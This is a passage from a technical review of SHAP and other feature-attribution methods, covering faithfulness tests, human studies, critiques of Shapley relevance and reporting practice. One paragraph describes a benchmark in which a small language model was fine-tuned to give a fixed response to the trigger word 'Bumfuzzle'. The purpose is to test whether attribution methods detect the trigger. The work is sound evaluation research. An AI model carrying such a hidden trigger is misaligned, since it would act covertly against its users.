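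A more accurate attribution can get a worse ranking score. The exact Shapley values for the second alarm, which needs its power supply D and at least one of A and B, rank A and B ahead of D. Restoring the features in the order A, B, D gives outputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, for an insertion score of 0.933. A noisy estimate that ranked D second would score 0.967.

Few experiments measure how faithfulness changes with the number of queries. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports the clearest one. Its method divides an image into nested shapes, treats each shape as a feature, and estimates the attributions with KernelSHAP. The experiment used three image classifiers, 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 satellite images from EuroSAT.

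| Coalitions sampled | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.871 | 0.264 |
| 64 | 0.873 | 0.248 |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.245 |
| 256 | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| 1,024 | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| 4,096 | 0.875 | 0.244 |

The paper says the scores level off after 1,024 coalitions, but to three decimal places they stop changing at 256. Most of the improvement in the deletion score comes from the first doubling of the number of coalitions. The attribution values may have kept improving without affecting the scores, since these tests use only the order of the attributions.

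Rankings also stabilized before values in *GRAIL* (2026), which explains predictions about time series such as heartbeats. With 128 sampled orderings, the ranking of the regions had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the largest run, but the noise was still about 14% of the average attribution.

Large estimation errors lower faithfulness scores. In one hand-built network from the XAI-Units benchmark, each of ten continuous features is paired with an on/off feature that cancels its effect. Lee and colleagues measured the mean squared distance between each method's attributions and the ones they expected. It was 0.055 for permutation sampling and 0.470 for KernelSHAP. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so the gap must come mainly from estimation error.

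We can check this by estimating the error of exact Shapley values. Suppose a feature would add 1 to the output, but its partner cancels it. The expected attributions are 1 and −1, whereas Shapley's rule gives 0.5 and −0.5. Gradient methods give both features 0, and their squared error is 0.175. Exact Shapley values miss by half as much, so their squared error should be a quarter of that, or about 0.044. Permutation sampling came close to 0.044, while KernelSHAP did worse than the gradient methods. Lee and colleagues don't state how many queries permutation sampling or KernelSHAP used.

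*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values for a different task, measuring which variables distort the apparent effect of a treatment. With 1,024 queries, RegressionMSR and KernelSHAP gave more credit to the true confounders than maximum sample reuse did, and their advantage grew with the number of variables. Larger budgets kept improving the results for problems with 25 to 100 variables, so the plateau at 256 in the image experiment does not hold for every problem.

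The evidence is limited overall. None of these studies reports deletion or insertion scores for newer estimators such as OddSHAP, so it is unclear whether their lower estimation error improves those scores.

### Eight value functions and 37 reviewers

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues compared eight value functions on automatic tests and with people. They used five datasets on maternal health, credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud, with 6 to 54 features, and trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on each.

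Every version used the same kind of trained explainer, as in FastSHAP, which was meant to leave the value function as the only difference. The deletion score measures how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain as the top features are removed, and the insertion score measures how quickly they become confident again.

In the human part, 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The reviewers saw a risk score, a chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the raw feature values. For each case they decided whether there was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

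The last three columns below are odds ratios. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with showing no explanation, so a confidence ratio of 1.58 means that the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% higher. The clarity ratios compare each version with the average explanation.

| Removed features replaced with | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
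|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average values | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from real records (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar records (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
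| Values from altered inputs with a target output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The two explanations that scored best on the automatic tests were the ones reviewers found least clear. The explanation based on zeros had the best deletion score, and the one based on records with outputs in a chosen range had the best insertion score. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared scores with ratings case by case, controlling for difficulty and experience, none of the standard automatic measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although people often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

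Part of the mismatch may exist because reviewers saw only four features, while deletion and insertion depend on the order of all of them.

No version reliably improved accuracy, though several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Reviewers were much less accurate when the model's score was wrong, and the explanations did not prevent this. However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For values drawn separately for each feature, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

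The trained explainers also differed in accuracy. They agreed with a long KernelSHAP run on the top feature in 90% of cases with zeros, 63% with the conditional version and 53% with the altered inputs. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect estimation error as well as the value function.

The deletion scores also differ little among the eight versions compared with how much they vary across datasets and models. If the test replaced removed features with zeros, it also favored the zero version, which removes features the same way.

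GRAIL's Shapley-type attributions beat 12 other methods on all six time-series datasets, with rank correlations between 0.657 and 0.921. To remove parts of each series, the test used the same generative model that defined the attributions, so these results show how well a method can do when the test matches its definition.

### SHAP and LIME on tabular data

SHAP has no consistent lead over LIME on tabular data. Two 2026 studies scored attributions by how well their order matches the model's behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* averaged its results over sets of models with similar accuracy. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* explained one type of neural network on three tasks, with ten training runs per task.

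| Data | SHAP | LIME | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.626 | 0.711 | about 0 |
| Wine quality | 0.290 | 0.313 | about 0 |
| Neural network, first task | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Neural network, second task | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Neural network, third task | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The two studies use different scores, so only results in the same row can be compared. The 95% intervals for SHAP and LIME overlap in all three neural-network tasks. On the wine data, LIME did slightly better even though it ranked the same feature first for every model.

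Ranking tests can also show little difference between methods, or between a method and random orders. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) removed features in order of importance and measured the average change in the prediction. For a model of mobile-phone prices, SHAP and LIME both scored 0.980 because they ranked the features identically, while random orders scored 0.666. For a model of retail orders, TreeSHAP scored 0.390, not far above the 0.325 for random orders.

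### Models with known behaviour

XAI-Units allows a more detailed comparison. The table gives the mean squared error for the hand-built networks, so lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicts | Interactions | Logical AND | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
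| Permutation sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, ordinary regression | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| LIME, Lasso | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Every method handles a weighted sum well. In the interaction network, an on/off switch changes the weight of a continuous feature. If the switch raises the weight from 1 to 3, both inputs are 1, and both baselines are 0, the expected answer gives all 3 units of output to the continuous feature. Shapley's rule gives the feature 2 units and the switch 1, because the switch raised the weight.

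The expected answers for conflicts and interactions also follow opposite orderings, with the continuous feature first for conflicts and the switch first for interactions. Shapley values average over both orderings, so even exact ones can't match either set of expected answers. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with a convention for dividing joint effects.

The rankings changed when Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data. Integrated Gradients and permutation sampling swapped places on both conflicts, where they scored 0.060 and 0.068 respectively, and interactions, where they scored 0.084 and 0.074. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the trained networks did not reproduce the intended behaviour perfectly. Still, a large lead on a hand-built network did not persist on a trained network doing the same task.

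Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They scored each method by comparing the credit it gave this word with the positive credit it gave the others. Removing one word at a time scored 1.000, permutation sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. Removing one word at a time, the simplest method, suits this task because a single word determines the response. The methods ranked in the same order on a second version of the model that responded to the trigger less consistently, but all their scores were below 0.08.

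### Image classifiers

In the image comparison by Gevaert and colleagues, sound theory didn't guarantee better scores. DeepSHAP takes much more computation than DeepLIFT because it uses many reference images instead of one. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT for about 60% to 80% of images on most tests. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better for most images on almost every test. Simple gradients sometimes scored nearly as well as either method.

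Gevaert and colleagues also found that methods with coarse heat maps and methods that score individual pixels did well on different tests. KernelSHAP's heat maps are coarse because it groups pixels into regions, and Grad-CAM's are coarse because it uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. These two methods did best on a test that adds a patch designed to change the prediction and checks whether the attribution highlights the patch.

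The same division appears in Prabhakaran and colleagues' comparison on five image datasets, averaged over three classifiers. Each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

| Data | KernelSHAP (regions) | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.144 / 0.435 | 0.253 / 0.685 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.138 / 0.776 | 0.147 / 0.572 | 0.258 / 0.555 |
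| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.364 / 0.616 | 0.197 / 0.277 | 0.453 / 0.555 |
| Waterbirds (birds) | 0.337 / 0.890 | 0.312 / 0.818 | 0.420 / 0.852 |
| TissueMNIST (tissue cells) | 0.157 / 0.445 | 0.170 / 0.215 | 0.174 / 0.460 |

Among these three methods, KernelSHAP has the best insertion score on four datasets, while Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score on three. The size of the pieces each method scores probably explains much of this difference. Removing scattered pixels can disrupt an image quickly, but restoring them to a blank image reveals little of the object, and less than restoring a whole region does.

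Of the methods tested, MorphoSHAP had the best insertion score on four datasets and the best deletion score on three. But its test added and removed the same shapes it used as features, with the same grey fill. The other methods were tested on their own pixels or regions, so the comparison can't show whether MorphoSHAP's attributions were better or its shapes were just better suited to the test.

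Prabhakaran and colleagues also asked 43 people to identify objects from images that showed only the parts an explanation had highlighted. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, although MorphoSHAP had much better automatic scores on ImageNet. When asked which explanation was easiest to interpret, they chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%.

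A network can learn to maximise insertion or deletion scores directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained such a network to rank pixels and report that it scores better on average than existing methods. They also report good results on checks not used in its training, including one that randomises the classifier's weights.

### Features inside a language model

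*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested attributions by changing the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

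1. They trained a probe, a logistic regression that predicts from these features whether a film review is positive.
2. They computed SHAP values for the probe and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.
3. They increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
4. They calculated rank correlations between the attributions and these changes over 116 features, first for size alone and then with the signs included.

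They repeated this with a small neural network as the probe. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Probe and method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe: Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
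| Neural probe: gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP moderately tracked the size of the effects but not their direction, while the linear probe's weights did the reverse. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input give exactly the same attributions as SHAP for the linear probe, so the three methods differ only on the neural probe. There, their rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none matched the measured effects nearly as well. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they identify causes correctly.

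Averaging probably explains why SHAP lost the direction. For a linear probe, the average attribution of feature j is

wⱼ · (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in the background)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. The background consisted of 100 sentences from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and is about as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.50 in the explained sentences and 0.52 in the background. Its average attribution is −0.04, even though increasing it makes the probe's output more positive. The weight keeps the correct sign.

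Attributions for single sentences avoid this problem. They tracked the direction of the effect much better than the averaged ones, although the correlation was still weak. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on 100 sentences by switching off features that were active in each sentence. With the linear probe, the average correlation with direction was 0.144 for single-sentence SHAP values and −0.311 for the averaged ones. The single-sentence values did better in 88% of the sentences.

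SHAP did better than the weights when the researchers added a short clause with a positive or negative word to a neutral sentence. It ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones 79% of the time, compared with 61% for the weights and 50% for chance. When the researchers instead deleted the only such word in a sentence, both methods were close to chance, at 52% and 50%.

These results apply to one small model, one layer and one task. The attributions explain the probe, but the test measures GPT-2's behaviour. SHAP could therefore explain the probe correctly and still get a low correlation, if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between the two words.

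Smaller samples gave similar average correlations. Over ten random draws of 20 features each, the averages were 0.264 for SHAP with size and 0.320 for the linear probe's weights with direction. No individual result remained significant after correction across all the draws, which is unsurprising with only 20 features in each.

### Where each method led

| Data | Test | Best result | How far the ranking carries over |
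|---|---|---|---|
| Five risk datasets, eight value functions | Deletion | Zeros | Small differences; reviewers found this version least clear |
| Five risk datasets, eight value functions | Insertion | Records with outputs in a chosen range | Reviewers also found this version unclear |
| House prices and wine, SHAP and LIME | Rank correlation | LIME | Narrow lead on wine; no consistent lead on other tables |
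| Hand-built networks with conflicts | Distance from expected answer | Permutation sampling | Lost its lead on trained networks |
| Hand-built networks with interactions | Distance from expected answer | Gradient methods and DeepLIFT | Lost their lead on trained networks |
| Language model with a trigger word | Credit for the trigger | Removing one word at a time | Same order in both versions; only one word mattered |
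| ImageNet, DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT | Most tests | DeepSHAP | Reversed on MNIST |
| Five image datasets, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | Insertion | KernelSHAP on four | Grad-CAM led on tissue cells |
| Five image datasets, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | Deletion | Integrated Gradients on three | KernelSHAP led on galaxies and tissue cells |
| GPT-2 features, linear probe | Size of causal effect | SHAP, identical to the gradient methods | Similar for SHAP with a neural probe; untested on other models |
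| GPT-2 features, linear probe | Direction of causal effect | Probe weights | Applies to averaged attributions; untested on other models |

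## What can be concluded from an accurate attribution

A reader can draw wrong conclusions from Shapley values even when they are computed exactly for the chosen value function. For example, signal C of the alarm gets −0.208, but this output did not depend on C, and C can get a quite different number in another model that makes the same predictions.

### Credit for a feature the prediction doesn't need

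In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. One of their examples has four yes/no inputs and can be pictured as a fault detector with three sensors and a power switch. It outputs 1 when the switch and exactly two of the sensors are on, and 0 otherwise. All 16 input combinations are equally likely. When everything is on, the output is 0.

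The switch gets the largest attribution, even though turning it off would leave this output at 0. Turning off any one sensor would change the output to 1. Fixing all three sensors at their current values guarantees an output of 0 whatever the switch does, and no set of inputs that leaves out a sensor guarantees it.

| Sensors known to be on | v(S), switch unknown | v(S), switch known to be on | Contribution of the switch |
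|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random ordering, the switch is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three sensors. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of the last column, 0.172. All four attributions must add up to −0.1875, which leaves −0.120 for each sensor.

Huang and Marques-Silva call the switch irrelevant to this prediction because it belongs to no minimal sufficient set of features. A feature that belongs to at least one such set is relevant. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. LENS would return the minimal sufficient sets if its precision threshold were 1. An irrelevant feature also belongs to no minimal set of features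 whose change could alter the prediction.

Irrelevance concerns a single prediction, and the switch does affect the output for other inputs, such as those with two sensors on. It therefore changes the value of some coalitions, so Shapley's null-player condition doesn't require its attribution to be zero. The three-signal alarm has a milder case of the same problem. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the only minimal sufficient set is A and B, so C is irrelevant. It still gets an attribution of −0.208, though this is smaller in magnitude than those of A and B.

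Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions like the fault detector exist for any number of features from four upwards. In a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva reports how common these problems are among all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no inputs.

| Problem, for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero attribution | 99.67% |
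| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% |

These shares overstate how often the problems occur, because a function counts as affected even if only one of its 16 inputs is. The talk lists 105,184 cases of an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one among 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, so this happens in at most about 10% of combinations. An irrelevant feature ranks first in fewer than 0.2%. Most of these functions are also very different from trained models, so the rates in practice could be higher or lower.

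A feature can determine a prediction and still have a Shapley value of 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a small tree that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is on. If x₁ is off, the tree outputs 1.5 when x₂ is on and −0.5 when x₂ is off. When both are on, x₁ alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25. Learning that x₁ is on raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if x₂ is unknown, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if x₂ is known. The Shapley value of x₁ averages these two changes, so they cancel.

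### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with a corrected one, in which v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. They proved that a feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

| Model and input | Ordinary attributions | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detector, everything on | Sensors −0.120 each, switch 0.172 | Sensors 0.333 each, switch 0 |
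| Small tree, x₁ and x₂ on | x₁ 0, x₂ 0.25 | x₁ 1, x₂ 0 |
| Three-signal alarm, A and B on, C off | A 0.292, B 0.292, C −0.208 | A 0.5, B 0.5, C 0 |
| Second alarm, with power supply D, all on | A 0.117, B 0.117, D 0.092 | A 0.167, B 0.167, D 0.667 |

The last row shows a practical benefit of the corrected scores. The best two-feature rules for the second alarm include D, which the corrected scores rank first and the ordinary scores rank last.

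The corrected scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. They also give a coalition no credit unless it guarantees the prediction, so one that secures the prediction for 99.9% of matching inputs counts the same as one that has no effect. If only the complete input guarantees the prediction, all n features get 1/n, even if one of them almost entirely determines it. This may be common in models with many features, where some unusual combination of values can often change the output.

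Létoffé and colleagues also tried a softer version, in which v(S) is the precision of the rule that fixes S. They tested it on six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs. The SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the softer version never did. But it can't help with a yes/no model. For the fault detector, it only reverses every sign, so the switch still has the largest attribution.

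Corrected scores are also harder to compute. Computing them is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva calls a prototype. It estimates the scores by permutation sampling. For complex models, it checks whether a set of features is sufficient only against a sample of inputs. The set passes if no sampled input has the same values for those features but a different prediction. In the paper's tests, nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds on average on tabular data and 49 seconds on images of handwritten digits, where SHAP took 281 seconds.

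Checking against a sample creates a new weakness. If the sample is the training data, a column with a different value in every record, such as a customer number, will by itself look sufficient for any prediction, because no other record shares its value. The same fault gave the census sampling weight a good reverse precision.

The 2026 paper compares the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the top features the most weight. The average was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.37 on the Adult census data, and 0.00 on the digits. This comparison alone doesn't support Marques-Silva's conclusion that SHAP's results are of very poor quality, because it uses the corrected scores as the standard. It shows that two value functions rank features differently, as they do in the small examples above.

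### Whether Shapley values answer a different question

A natural reply to the objection is that ordinary Shapley values were never meant to measure relevance. Someone who has no sensor readings and learns that the detector's switch is on should double their expected output, from 0.1875 to 0.375, and the positive attribution correctly reflects this. The attribution measures how much a value changes the expected output, averaged over what else might be known, whereas relevance is about whether the prediction needs that value once everything is known.

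The critics accept part of this. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's rule, so this is another dispute about how to define v(S). It is also partly about wording. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. Huang and Marques-Silva take this to mean influence on the prediction being explained, but the axiom applies only to features that never change the value of any coalition.

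The objection is still right that people tend to misread attributions. Neither a large attribution nor a zero shows whether the prediction depends on the feature. A reader can check this directly by changing one feature at a time, which takes a few model runs and separates the detector's sensors from its switch. This check can miss features that matter only in combination, but a search for sufficient sets would find them.

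### What an attribution reveals about the rest of the model

Readers often use an explanation of one prediction to draw conclusions about the whole model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when this is justified. They compare what a reader knows before and after seeing the explanation.

1. Start with a set F of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees.
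2. Reveal the prediction f(x), and keep only the models in F that make the same prediction for x. Call this set F-predict.
3. Reveal the explanation, and keep only the models in F-predict that would get the same explanation for x. Call this set F-explain.
4. Measure how complex each set is. The explanation is informative if F-explain is less complex than F-predict.

The measure is Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a set of models can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, and give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then find the model g in the set that matches the labels best, and average the result over many draws:

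Rₙ = E[max over g of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)]

If the models' outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the set can fit every labelling, the complexity is 1. A lower value means some patterns of behaviour are impossible.

An explanation must do more than rule out a few models. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so seeing a gradient of zero at x rules out only the trees that split exactly at x. The remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as before.

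An attribution can be very informative if the reader already knows a lot about the model. Suppose the reader knows that the model is a yes/no function of three yes/no signals, that all eight inputs are equally likely, and that the output is 1 for A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. There are 128 such functions. Solving the Shapley equations shows that only one of them, the alarm, has attributions of 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24, so this attribution identifies the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove a weaker general result, that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid.

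### Why SHAP is uninformative for unrestricted trees

The result reverses if the features are continuous and the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Günther and colleagues prove this assuming exact marginal Shapley values, so estimation error does not affect the result.

1. Every coalition value except v(∅) is an average over inputs that share at least one feature value with x. The attributions therefore depend only on the model's outputs for such inputs and on its overall average output.
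2. With continuous features, a randomly drawn input almost never shares an exact value with x.
3. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the n drawn inputs in its own tiny leaf and give it any output. The leaves can be small enough to avoid every input that shares a value with x.
4. The tree can make up for any change in its average output elsewhere, so the prediction for x and all its attributions stay the same.
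5. The trees that fit the explanation can therefore match random labels as well as the trees that fit only the prediction. The complexity hasn't fallen, so the explanation is uninformative.

Suppose a lender explains its decision about an applicant aged 41.37 with an income of $30,127.45. If nothing else is known about the model, it could treat the next thousand applicants in any way, provided none has exactly the same age or income. More explanations of the same kind don't rule this out, because a deep enough tree can match any finite number of them and still treat applicants who share none of the explained ages or incomes in any way.

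An accurate attribution may not restrict the model's behavior at nearby inputs, even in an additive model, which many people regard as the ideal case for SHAP. Such a model adds up one curve per feature, and a feature's marginal attribution is the height of its curve at x minus the curve's average. If the curves can be trees of any depth, an attribution of 0.2 for age 41 doesn't restrict the curve at age 42.

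If the model is a decision tree of depth at most K, SHAP becomes informative for large enough samples. By efficiency, the attributions and f(x) together determine the model's average output. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. If fitting a set of labelled points takes all of them, the tree's outputs elsewhere can vary little, so its average can take only a limited range of values. Some labellings would require an average that contradicts the attributions, so the reader can rule them out.

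This positive result is limited. The proof works for any fixed K but needs at least 2^K points. A sum of 400 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 2,400, so the guarantee would apply only to impossibly large samples. "Informative" also means only that complexity falls by some amount. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation gives or how much a user would need.

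The negative result also has limits. Every trained tree has a finite depth, and a developer who knows that depth has information that the result assumes the reader lacks. The result also assumes that no two inputs share a value, which fails for tables with many yes/no columns. Finally, the definition covers only what the attribution reveals about other inputs, and leaves open whether someone learns something useful about how this output differs from the average.

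### Stating more than the attribution

Günther and colleagues propose two remedies. The provider can narrow down the possible models by disclosing facts about the model, such as a limit on its depth or on how quickly its output can change. Or the provider can attest that the explanation holds for a whole region instead of a single point.

They define a locally stable explanation as the explanation together with a radius r and a constant δ. For any two inputs x and y within distance r of the input explained, the explanations must satisfy

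‖e(x) − e(y)‖ ≤ δ · ‖x − y‖

This provably makes gradients informative for models with bounded slopes, although a gradient at a single point is not informative for them. Similarly, an anchor rule with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth, because it rules out every model that gives a different label anywhere in the region the rule covers. At a precision of 0.99, the rule is uninformative, because a tree can have any finite number of exceptions in tiny leaves within that region.

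The paper doesn't prove that stability makes SHAP informative, but efficiency gives a reason to expect it. If the attributions change slowly throughout a region, the model's output must also change slowly there. With d features and Euclidean distance, the outputs for x and y can differ by at most √d · δ · ‖x − y‖. This bound rules out models whose output jumps between neighbouring inputs.

Someone still has to verify the claim about the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that outsiders may need a huge number of inputs to do this if the region is small. A model's owner can also make attributions misleading, so outsiders can't take the claim on trust.

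Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations of single predictions are appropriate for auditing or for the right to an explanation under the European Union's AI Act. Their theorems support this doubt for an auditor who receives only the attribution values. An auditor who can query the model is much better placed, and could test its behaviour without attributions.

### Predicting how the model responds to a change

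An applicant cannot reliably infer from a positive attribution for income that a higher income would raise the score further. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that such inferences can be no better than guessing. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, such as neural networks.

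For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we explain its prediction for x = 0.8.

| Model | Output at 0.8 | Average output | Attribution | Output at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs x | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Outputs 0.3 if x is below 0.6, and 1.6 − x otherwise | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both models give the same prediction and the same attribution, but raising x has opposite effects in the two models. With only one feature, the efficiency property requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average output. The attribution therefore compares x = 0.8 with the whole population, while the applicant wants to compare it with x = 0.9.

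The theorem doesn't apply if the reader knows enough about the model. In a linear model, for example, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the exact slope. For other models, it is usually better to answer a specific question by running the model on the changed input.

### Models that agree on predictions but not on attributions

Several models often predict equally well, and a developer has to choose one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tests whether this choice affects the explanation by comparing the SHAP attributions of tree-based, linear and neural models that make the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5. Attributions were much more similar between models of the same type than between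 models of different types.

In one example, boosted trees and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk. Prior convictions get the most credit in the trees' attributions (38%), while age gets the most in the regression's (42%).

Thackshanaramana traces the gap between model types to interactions. In a linear model, the values of other features can't affect a feature's attribution. Trees can represent joint effects, which Shapley's rule divides among the features involved. Thackshanaramana argues that the gap persists no matter how much data the models train on, as long as the true relationship contains an interaction.

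But two models that produce the same number for every possible input have the same marginal attributions, whatever their type. So if the attributions differ, the models must give different numbers for some input. They may disagree on unrealistic inputs, like the two alarms that match whenever B copies A, or they may give the same labels but different scores. Thackshanaramana defines agreement by labels, so a model that gives a label a score of 51% can count as equivalent to one that gives it 99%.

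In the three-signal alarm example, the linear score A + B + 2C − 1.5 is positive for exactly the five inputs that set off the alarm, so the two models give the same label for all eight inputs. But their attributions for A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 are quite different.

| Model and output explained | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, label | 0.292 | 0.292 | −0.208 |
| Linear model, score | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

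C has the smallest attribution in the alarm and the largest in the linear model. Both sets of numbers are exact.

The 35.4% figure therefore mixes differences in how models use features with differences in their scores. Rank correlation over all features can also be low because unimportant features change places. The study's control experiment is also hard to interpret. With training differences removed, attributions from models of the same type had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation, but this could just mean that the models were almost identical.

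Smaller modelling choices can also change attributions, as switching from a Lasso to an elastic net did in the leukaemia experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Equally accurate models can give different attributions, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. A rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model the lender used, and different attributions from another model don't make that explanation wrong. A researcher looking for the causes of a disease has no reason to prefer one of several equally accurate models, so a feature that ranks high in only one of them is weak evidence of a cause. The same applies to anyone who reads the defendant's attributions as the reasons why people reoffend.

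### What a report should state

Pliatsika's card covers most of the choices behind the calculation. A report that others will rely on also needs to state how accurate the attributions are and what conclusions they support.

| State | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The model, its type and any known limits, such as depth or additivity | The same attribution reveals more about a simpler model |
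| The input, the output explained and its scale | Probabilities, log-odds and labels can give different rankings |
| The value function, the background data and the average output | The attributions explain only the difference from this average |
| Every attribution, or the top few with the total of the rest | A short list hides how much it leaves out |
| The estimator, the number of queries, the standard errors and any ties | Sampling noise can decide the order of close features |
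| Faithfulness scores, with the removal rule of each test | A test with the same rule as the attribution is easier to pass |
| The inputs to which the explanation applies, with its precision and coverage | Without this, readers have to guess |
| What happens when the main features change | Attributions don't show this reliably |
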